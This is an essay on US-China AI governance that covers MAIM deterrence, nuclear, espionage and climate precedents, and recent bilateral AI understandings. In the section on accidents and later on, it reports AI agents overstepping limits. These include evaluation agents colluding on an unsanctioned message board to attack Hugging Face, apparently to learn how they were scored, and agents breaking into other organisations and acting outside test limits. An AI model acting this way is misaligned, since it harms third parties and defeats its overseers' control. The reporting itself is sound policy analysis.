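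Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is supposed to deter because a government that expects its rivals to wreck a project before completion has little reason to pay for it. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of stopping the project from succeeding, so it does not require a force that can survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

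For the threat of sabotage to deter rivals, each side must be able to observe the other's chips, computing power and data centres, and what its leading scientists are doing. It must also be able to tell a data centre that serves ordinary customers from one that is automating AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues want the rivals to tell each other what would trigger sabotage, build data centres far from cities, and eventually allow AI-assisted inspections. They also want states to limit how well they protect their projects, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences.

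### Objections and replies

The other side has to know what will trigger the threat. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, ask where China would draw its red line if the United States advanced in steps too small to seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. They add that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and rivals seem unwilling to test that threshold. But a power grid failure would be obvious, whereas a laboratory could gradually hand its research over to AI systems without outsiders noticing.

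Waiting for recursion before acting might also be too late. The critic David Abecassis thinks recursion could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months or years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of advanced AI, wants earlier red lines from the start. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) suggests basing them on advanced chipmaking or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are easier to monitor than a model's abilities, but limits on them would delay some of the benefits of AI.

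Even a clear red line is of little use if neither side can see when the other crosses it. Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes that could result in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). American intelligence might see China stockpiling chips and sabotage the effort, when the chips were for an ordinary cloud-computing service. Or it might miss a new algorithm that needs few chips, as American officials largely did before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. More spying would reduce both errors but also help each side steal the technology it was monitoring.

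Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to help states get their rivals to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can start with what intelligence agencies already see, and that governments will not accept inspections without that kind of pressure. States could therefore start without inspections, but the early period would be the most dangerous because they would know the least then.

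Developers might also make their computing harder to find or destroy by spreading training across many sites or building underground. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects can withstand other kinds of sabotage, MAIM depends on the threat of missiles alone. Someone who appears to be a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* replied under Wildeford and Delaney's essay that states that value stability could agree to keep their computing concentrated and unprotected. Their vulnerability would then depend on an agreement, when it was supposed to be their reason for reaching one.

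Sabotage may only delay a project. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects without stopping them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is still useful. A state that has to protect its project against sabotage has less to spend on research, and if it continues despite repeated warnings, others will know what it intends.

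The most serious danger is that one side will attack early. Arnold argues that if each government expects the other to strike once its own project seems close to superintelligence, each has a reason to strike first. The target might also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. MAIM would then fail to deter the American project.

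In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers come from the race itself, and that without agreed warnings and inspections, rivals would still be tempted to strike and would know less about what the other side was doing. This is a reasonable case for preparing warnings and inspections, but it doesn't show that the resulting stand-off would be stable. A stand-off between two powers also would not give other states a norm to adopt.

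Other critics would prefer to reduce what a government would lose by coming second. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised MAIM soon after its publication, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr and Mueller have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience and draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War. A country that could withstand a rival's lead would have less reason to attack the rival's data centres.

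### Accidents and attackers that threaten both

The shared risk of accidents and terrorism may give the two powers a firmer basis for cooperation, because neither has to threaten its rival or judge how close that rival is to superintelligence.

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. Hugging Face is an American company whose platform people around the world use to share AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles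 Times.

An accident at one company had thus become another company's security problem. Both companies are American, but Chinese developers also publish their models on Hugging Face, so a more destructive attack could have harmed them too. In June, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) recounts that the break-in became public during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. If an agent had broken into a Chinese ministry's website instead, Beijing would have had to decide whether the break-in was an American attack.

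People can also turn an AI error into a crisis. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. The danger came from people believing the model's output, not from anyone losing control of the model, so tests of whether models obey their developers would not have prevented the incident. A direct line between the two militaries might have helped.

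Governments are already responding to some of the same dangers. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists four: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that their operators cannot reliably control. It describes similar measures in several countries. South Korean rules and a Chinese framework both single out models trained with around 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. An American executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme for giving the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release, and New York's law gives developers about 72 hours to report serious incidents. Shanghai AI Lab's framework requires tests for extreme risks.

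These measures show that governments share some worries, but they are not an agreement. The American testing scheme is voluntary, and loss of control is the most debated of the four risks, according to the opinion piece itself. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates may also have acted because they face the same dangers, regardless of what the leading powers did. If so, common norms could spread without a bargain between Washington and Beijing, though probably more slowly and with more gaps.

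### Leaders who expect to win

A government may accept that a race is dangerous and still want to win it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how supporters of racing see the choice. Two powers, A and B, can each race or hold back, and each box lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A gets more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

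Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that supporters of racing underestimate its dangers, which include accidents, misuse and preventive war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected harm to each power is 1.5 if one races and 2.5 if both do. A power that races alone now gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get if both held back. But if the other side races, racing gives it −0.5 and holding back gives it −1.5. Each therefore wants to hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. This is more hopeful because the two sides need reassurance about each other more than they need to change what they want. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also concludes that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries.

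But suppose A's leaders think winning alone would be worth 10 instead of 4, because it would give them a decisive and lasting advantage. Racing while B holds back is then worth 8.5 to them after subtracting the expected harm, so they race. The harm would have to exceed 7 to change their minds. Leaders hold back because of a shared danger only if they think it outweighs what they could gain by winning.

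*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains why greater danger might not restrain rival governments. In a nuclear stand-off, a government that waits avoids the catastrophe, so the worse a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. In the study's model of the AI race, whoever builds human-level AI first dominates everyone else, and a government that waits is just as exposed to a catastrophe its rival causes, so waiting makes it no safer. This conclusion assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway, which an agreement between them would try to change.

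Victory may not be so complete. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Abiri argues that countries that give up safety rules to gain a few months all become more vulnerable. The gap of about three months at the end of 2026 supports the point about short leads. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI systems do the research themselves. A government's willingness to cooperate may depend on which forecast its leaders believe, and they may have to choose before the evidence is clear.

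The two powers might also suffer unequally from the same accident. RAND, an American research organisation, suggested in July 2026 that even a modest advantage in resilience could help a country that lost the race to advanced AI pull ahead afterwards. This gives governments a good reason to prepare for accidents, but a government that expects to recover faster than its rival has less reason to help prevent them.

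### Exposed states without a say

Third states face many of these dangers and have little influence over them. Australian officials, for example, did not decide how OpenAI tested its agents. Under MAIM, a country that hosted another power's most advanced data centres would have possible targets for sabotage or missiles on its territory. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that such a conflict would have massive effects on the global economy, so even countries with no AI industry would suffer.

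This exposure gives governments good reason to want the United States and China to agree on safety. If the two powers made their companies isolate agents more securely during tests, Australia would be safer whether or not it signed anything. An exposed state might therefore welcome the agreement without adopting new rules itself.

Governments have more to fear from an agreement that restricts who may have advanced AI. The GCSP piece notes that India and many countries in the Global South judge AI governance by who gets access to the most advanced models, and on what conditions. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep such models from terrorists and other rogue actors. Few governments would object to that aim, but many would want to know who decides which buyers are too risky. MIRI's proposal to limit chipmaking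 and large data centres could be hardest on countries that have not yet built their own.

A government can want limits on what the leading companies do while opposing limits on what it may buy, as Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping suggests. Such a government could also have some bargaining power. Terrorists could rent computing power in any country that doesn't check who is renting it, so the two powers would need other countries to make those checks, and those countries could ask for access to advanced models in return.

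## What happened when rivals led together: nuclear arms, cyber espionage and climate

When the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to stop more states from building nuclear weapons in the 1960s, they also had to offer other countries something in return for their help. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is the best-documented case of joint leadership, in which rivals agree on a norm and use their combined influence to get other states to adopt it. The United States and China have since tried joint leadership with looser commitments, on climate change in 2014 and on commercial espionage in 2015.

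### How two rivals wrote a treaty

Ireland, rather than either superpower, started the campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons. It proposed a UN resolution in 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously approved a text based on an Irish draft in 1961 (Kimball 2018, *THE NPT AT 50*). The United States then spent several years on plans for a Multilateral Force, which would have given West Germany and other NATO allies a share in nuclear decisions. The Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that left room for such a force. In October 1964 China tested its first bomb, and other governments worried that India and Japan would be next. *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (National Security Archive 2008), a study of declassified American records, reports that the Multilateral Force was becoming a non-issue by August 1965, so the two powers could start proposing draft treaties.

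Serious drafting of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began in 1967. American and Soviet diplomats co-chaired an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, but they wrote the text privately, and on 24 August the two delegations submitted identical drafts. States without nuclear weapons would promise not to acquire them, and nuclear states would promise not to help them. Alberque (2017) shows from the historical record that the two powers jointly worded these promises so that NATO could keep its arrangements for sharing American nuclear weapons.

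The United States and the Soviet Union left the article on safeguards blank. Safeguards are the inspections and accounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody is diverting material from civilian reactors to weapons. Moscow had at first opposed them, then insisted that they cover the members of Euratom, the western European nuclear body, all of which belonged to NATO. The Euratom countries replied that they already inspected themselves. The United States proposed a compromise that let countries make their agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group. A Soviet diplomat reported that top officials in Moscow regarded this as an ultimatum, but Moscow accepted it in January 1968.

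Other governments changed the text too. Mexico was the first to ask for an article on nuclear disarmament, which became Article VI. In it, the parties undertake to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The United States wanted the treaty to be permanent but agreed to twenty-five years because Italy and West Germany wanted a time limit. Non-nuclear states also secured access to civilian nuclear technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes the exchange as a "grand bargain" in which most states would do without the bomb in return for peaceful nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament.

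### Pressure, assurances and membership

Washington's allies were among the hardest to persuade to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany had renounced making nuclear weapons in 1954, but a declassified document from the National Security Archive reports West German resentment that the Americans had sought agreement with Moscow before consulting NATO. American officials assured Bonn that the treaty would not interfere with NATO's nuclear planning, or with arrangements for West German forces to use American weapons if war broke out, but the government still held back. Willy Brandt's new coalition signed in November 1969, attaching its conditions in writing, and West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*.

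Canada, which gave India aid and nuclear technology, warned Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that the Canadian Parliament would probably demand a review of both if India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gandhi answered that India had to keep the option of making weapons because China and Pakistan were its neighbours. Pakistan then refused to sign without India, and Argentina and Chile held back because Brazil did. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier treats the spread of weapons as a large number of prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals like these, and shows how the superpowers could design a mix of threats and bribes to deal with them. Winning over one rival makes the other easier to persuade, but a refusal by one can lead both to refuse.

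In June 1968 the UN General Assembly endorsed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The votes did not reliably predict what states would do. Israel voted in favour but never joined. Taiwan and South Korea also voted in favour, and both later pursued nuclear weapons. Taiwan's secret programme ended under American pressure in the 1980s.

The treaty took effect in March 1970 with 46 parties, equal to a little over a third of the UN's membership at the time, and had 91 by May 1975. This fits Finnemore and Sikkink's tentative figure for a tipping point. But the two most powerful countries had been collecting signatures since the first day, so the later members may have joined under the same pressure as the earlier ones.

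France and China stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, although it recognised both as nuclear powers. France had called it a sham, saying it would neither stop the spread of weapons nor bring about disarmament, and China had denounced it as a superpower plot. Most of the world joined without them. South Africa, which had built a few bombs and dismantled them, joined in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine later joined as non-nuclear states and gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. The UN disarmament office's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* lists 191 members, more than any other arms limitation or disarmament agreement has. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons, though the UN total still includes it.

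### Coe and Vaynman's model

Some scholars see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain that most states wanted, others as a cartel that the superpowers used to keep everyone else weak. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue from a game-theoretic model that each account is incomplete without the other. Most states would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers than get a bomb along with all their neighbours, so they will abstain if they expect the others to. But a few want the bomb whatever others do, and unless someone stops them, the rest cannot count on their neighbours' restraint.

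An example with invented numbers shows how the two parts work together. Suppose twenty states could build a bomb, coercing each one costs 4, and a world without new nuclear powers is worth 30 to each superpower. Coercing all twenty would cost 80, or 40 each if the superpowers split it evenly, which is more than the 30 each would gain. If sixteen of the twenty will abstain as long as the others do, the superpowers need to coerce only four, at a total cost of 16, or 8 each.

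Besides saving money, acting together protects each superpower from being undercut by the other. If Washington alone pressured the four, Moscow could offer them protection and gain them as allies. Each superpower therefore needs to know that the other will not exploit its efforts. Coe and Vaynman call this cooperation collusion because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at other states' expense.

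In this model, a state can follow the leading powers even if they never pressure it. The sixteen abstain willingly, but they would have acted if nobody had stopped the four.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could have pushed for a nonproliferation treaty in the 1950s, but each then saw advantages in letting certain allies have the bomb. Both changed their minds after France and China became nuclear powers and much less obedient allies. Coe and Vaynman draw on archives about how the treaty came about and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They find that the two powers pressed others to accept the treaty, responded together to suspicious nuclear activity, and did not help states that the other was pressing. In 1977, for example, Moscow told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and pressure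 from several governments stopped it. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had not found.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of several scholars responding in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), thinks the model gets the motive wrong. He argues that the superpowers came to terms because the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear strength and each could now destroy the other, and that Moscow's chief concern was always West Germany, not China. A Soviet diplomat at the UN remarked that the treaty was directed against West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States wanted Pakistan's help, and its defense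 secretary said it would set aside its objections to the Pakistani nuclear programme for the time being. So the superpowers enforced the norm together when it suited their other aims, which is a weaker kind of joint leadership than the model requires.

### Would the members have abstained anyway?

American officials doubted that most of the votes they wanted would come from states that could build nuclear weapons. In planning for the 1968 debate, they hoped to isolate "near-nuclear" states such as India from the "overwhelming majority" that had no prospect of developing the bomb and so would give up no real nuclear option by joining the treaty.

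CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that states join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) whether or not they want a bomb, and that those that want one have every reason to hide it. A researcher who compares members with non-members therefore cannot tell how many members the treaty restrained.

States that could have built a bomb and were reluctant to sign are better evidence. A declassified official American history (State Department, 2018) lists nine "Problem Countries" of early 1968: Australia, Brazil, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Romania, West Germany and Yugoslavia. Seven eventually joined, though Brazil took until 1998. In Australia, Prime Minister John Gorton objected to giving up the nuclear option for twenty-five years, and atomic energy officials were confident that they could make a weapon at short notice. Australia signed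 in 1970 but ratified only in 1973, after the Labor Party, which was less worried about outside threats, had come to power. American persuasion may have secured the signature, but the change of government probably did more to bring about ratification.

American security guarantees may explain part of this restraint. A country under American nuclear protection has less need for its own bomb, whether or not it signs a treaty. The historian Hal Brands, another contributor to the 2017 forum, asks how much of West Germany's and South Korea's restraint came from the guarantee and how much from the American troops stationed there. The effects of the guarantees and the treaty are hard to separate because American officials planned them together. A 1966 State Department paper proposed a treaty alongside military aid and guarantees for India and stronger alliances with Japan and West Germany.

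Sanctions are another reason for doubt about joint leadership, since the United States could impose them alone. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that since the late 1970s they have worked mostly by deterring governments from starting weapons programmes. On his account, the visible cases are mainly failures because they involve governments that had already decided to bear sanctions. In an ISSF roundtable on Miller's book, Coe agreed that American sanctions had been effective. The treaty's renewal also owed a great deal to one power. *A subtle call to greatness* describes how American diplomats outmanoeuvred a large majority of other states in 1995 to make the treaty permanent, which the two superpowers together had not achieved during the Cold War. Russia also wanted the extension, but it was no longer the equal of the United States.

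In 1966 it was reasonable to expect far more nuclear powers than there are today. American intelligence had warned that as many as fifteen countries had incentives to build nuclear weapons. Only five more have built them since the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed, including South Africa, which later gave them up. The superpowers' agreement probably deserves some of the credit, mainly for a dozen or so capable states and their neighbours, but little for the rest of the treaty's 191 parties.

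### A privilege of the few

Many states resented the treaty from the beginning. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*, and Italian officials complained of "second-class status". Resentment grew as the nuclear states kept their weapons. The Soviet stockpile rose from under 10,000 warheads in 1968 to about 40,000 in 1986. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology agreed to trade with India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. India therefore received one of the treaty's main benefits without accepting its obligations.

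In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether. None of the nuclear powers has joined it. Its supporters stayed in the NPT and were asking the nuclear powers to accept the rule that everyone else already kept.

The treaty's members have also stopped agreeing on how to carry it forward. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that their conference, held about every five years, failed in May 2026 to adopt a final document for the third time in a row. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 and Russia in 2022. In 2026 the United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never have nuclear weapons, and Iran objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The delegates still expressed general support for the treaty.

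Bell and colleagues (2023) attribute the success of American policy to the country's material power and to agreement at home, which kept its promises believable for many years. Julia Macdonald, in the 2017 forum, asks what would happen if the United States stopped enforcing the norm, and whether China would work with it as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, warned in January 2026 that a three-way arms race would tempt states that had abstained for decades.

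### The 2015 understanding on commercial espionage

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to benefit its own companies. Both could still spy for national security. The United States already said that it did not steal secrets for its companies, so most of the change had to come from China, which agreed under threat. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and shortly before Xi's visit newspapers reported that Washington was preparing sanctions.

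Other governments adopted the norm within weeks. Britain reached a similar understanding with China in October, and in November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the same principle for all members. Australia and Canada made their own agreements with China in 2017. Most of these governments saw themselves as victims of such theft, so they gave up nothing by making the promise and were using the American success to obtain the same protection from China.

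In the same year, experts from twenty governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the UN on eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace. Two of them were that states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack its computer emergency teams. In December, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms. The experts had finished in the summer, so the understanding Obama and Xi reached in September cannot explain their agreement.

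The understanding may not have reduced theft either. FireEye, an American security company, reported in June 2016 that break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of working from China had fallen steeply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding. FireEye suggested that the American indictments and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces had contributed. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had kept trying to break into American technology and drug companies in the weeks after the announcement. More skilful hackers may also have taken over some of the army's work, in which case security companies would have detected fewer break-ins even if theft had not fallen.

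By late 2018, during a trade war, American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking its 2015 promise. In December prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers, whom they linked to the Ministry of State Security, over a long campaign against companies that run other firms' computer systems. The threat of sanctions had helped produce the promise, but Washington had since imposed tariffs on much of China's trade, so Beijing had less to gain by keeping it.

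The UN talks also faltered in June 2017, when a new group of experts broke up without a report, chiefly because its members disagreed about how international law, including the right of self-defence, applies to cyber operations. In December 2018 the General Assembly created two rival processes. It voted 119 to 46 for a Russian proposal to set up a working group open to every member, and 138 to 12 for an American-backed proposal to set up another small group of experts. At least 64 of the UN's 193 members must therefore have voted for both. In 2021 both groups reached agreement and reaffirmed the eleven norms of 2015, which many other states had defended in both forums.

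### From Beijing to Paris

On 12 November 2014, Obama and Xi jointly announced climate targets in Beijing. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 26 to 28 percent from their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The two countries produced roughly 40 percent of the world's emissions. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only rich countries had targets, and the protocol's American opponents had argued that it made no sense for the United States to cut emissions while China did not. Once both countries had targets, other governments found it harder to use either one as an excuse for not acting.

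The announcement said countries' responsibilities differed "in light of different national circumstances", which softened the old division between rich and poor countries. Negotiators in Lima adopted the phrase a month later, and it became part of the Paris Agreement in December 2015. By then more than 180 countries had submitted climate plans. The United States and China formally joined the agreement on the same day in September 2016, and it took effect two months later.

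Some of this would have happened without the two leaders. Governments had decided in Warsaw in 2013 that each country would prepare its own contribution, and the EU had adopted its 2030 target three weeks before the Beijing announcement. The Paris Agreement also made joining easy, since each government chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The two leaders probably did more to make a universal agreement possible than to determine what each country promised.

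The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement shows how other states responded when a leading power dropped a norm, which the nuclear case does not. After President Trump announced the withdrawal in June 2017, the other nineteen members of the G20 declared the agreement irreversible. Nicaragua and Syria, which had stayed out, joined that year. The United States left in November 2020, returned in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. No other government had left by then.

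Türkiye was a partial exception. It had signed but not ratified the agreement, and President Erdoğan said in July 2017 that the American decision to withdraw made ratification less likely. Its parliament ratified only in October 2021, after the United States had returned and at about the time Türkiye obtained some $3 billion in climate loans. Other governments may have remained members but done less than they would have if the United States had stayed.

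### What differed, and what it means for AI

Verification was easier for the nuclear rivals because IAEA inspectors mainly visit states without nuclear weapons, so the treaty could work without either superpower opening its arsenal to the other. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains that arms control usually fails because inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may also reveal secrets that side could use in an attack. Even the inspections of non-nuclear states had gaps. Iraq's secret programme came to light only after its defeat in 1991, and the IAEA then sought wider powers. The espionage understanding had no inspectors, and outsiders relied on what security companies could detect. In the climate case, energy statistics and satellites gave others a fair idea of a country's emissions, whatever its government reported.

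Both the nuclear and the climate agreements came with benefits for other states, such as civilian reactors, security guarantees and climate finance. States could not always count on these benefits. The Obama administration promised $3 billion to the UN's Green Climate Fund and had paid $1 billion when Trump took office and stopped the rest. In the espionage case, the main inducement was the threat of sanctions on China, and other states needed no reward to condemn thefts from their own companies.

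The nuclear norm was the most durable of the three and required the least change from the rivals who promoted it, because they could keep their own weapons while telling others not to build any. The espionage norm required China to change its own conduct and lost much of its force within about three years. The climate norm survived an American withdrawal, but American emissions in 2024 were about a fifth below their 2005 level, short of the cut Obama had promised by 2025.

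An American and Chinese agreement on who may build the most capable AI models would resemble the NPT. Both depend on scarce equipment, chips for AI and enrichment plants for nuclear weapons, and both could offer peaceful uses in return for restraint. But Coe and Vaynman's bargain works because most states can do without the bomb, while hardly any government wants to do without advanced AI. In the numerical example, if only four of the twenty states abstained willingly, each superpower would lose 32 by coercing the other sixteen, more than the 30 it would gain. Open-weight models also spread more easily than reactors, because one company's release can supply every country at once. The bargain looks more promising for narrower norms, such as refusing to let AI systems help people make biological weapons, because few governments want that ability to spread.

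Limiting the rivals' own AI projects would be even harder, because each side would have to check the other, which the NPT's negotiators avoided requiring. A promise not to use AI for particular attacks, such as those on power grids, would be closer to the understanding on cyber espionage. Both governments could make it quickly and other states would gladly endorse it, but secret agencies could break it with little fear of discovery.

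National AI laws are more like climate plans, since governments choose their own rules and change them after elections. Falling prices for solar panels and batteries gave countries a reason to continue their climate policies after the United States withdrew. AI safety measures may spread in the same way if they are cheap or make products more reliable. But governments will be tempted to compete by dropping measures that slow companies down.

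## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and who followed

The United States and China have reached a handful of understandings on AI since May 2024, but they have signed no treaty that other governments could join. Both governments put some of these understandings in writing, while others are known only from what one official said afterwards. Other governments can adopt a norm only if they can find out what it is, so whether an understanding is in writing matters as much as its content.

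| When and where | What it was about | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Officials exchanged views on the risks of AI | Separate summaries, no joint text |
| November 2024, Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | In both governments' written accounts |
| May 2026 | A protocol to keep advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors | The US Treasury secretary said it |
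| September 2026, Washington | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | In both governments' written accounts |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Guardrails of some kind | President Trump said it |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions | The US Treasury secretary said it |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Keeping AI under human control | In China's written account, as Xi's own appeal |

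### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, where the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. Each side published its own summary of the meeting. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

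The two presidents achieved more when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the written accounts of the meeting, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that militaries should develop AI prudently and responsibly, but that commitment is too vague to break. The nuclear statement is the closest the two countries have come to a written norm on AI, although it does not mention AI.

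The promise is narrow because it covers only the decision to launch. A president making that decision relies on satellites, radar and analysts. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a human would still decide, but on false information. The two governments did not define control or provide any way to check it, and neither is likely to let the other inspect the software in its nuclear command system. The promise was also easy to make, because few leaders would want to give a machine their own power to start a nuclear war. Still, hearing the other side make it had some value for each government.

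### A dialogue and a channel for incidents

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the talks on AI later resumed between officials who handle trade, rather than the diplomats and security officials who had met in Geneva. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York days before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials can more easily link AI to tariffs and chips, so a dispute over either could interrupt the talks on safety.

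The White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. The Chinese list, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), followed the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the AI passages from both lists. In the American list, the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet next "by November 2026", and agreed to a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not only for systems vastly better than humans. The Chinese list has almost the same wording but uses "AI" throughout, although the White House had announced that both sides would call the technology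 "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

These are commitments to talk, and they don't limit what either country builds or uses. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Either government might have recent incidents to report. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists three other organisations that Anthropic's models compromised that month. It also lists cases in which Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, acted outside the limits of their safety tests. The channel would not include other affected countries. Australia, whose government website an OpenAI agent broke into in June, would have to rely on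 Washington to tell it about such an incident.

The Chinese list also includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". It could help if an AI error led one side's forces to misread the other's, as nearly happened with the Chinese ship in the Middle East. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought these steps could stop problems from escalating.

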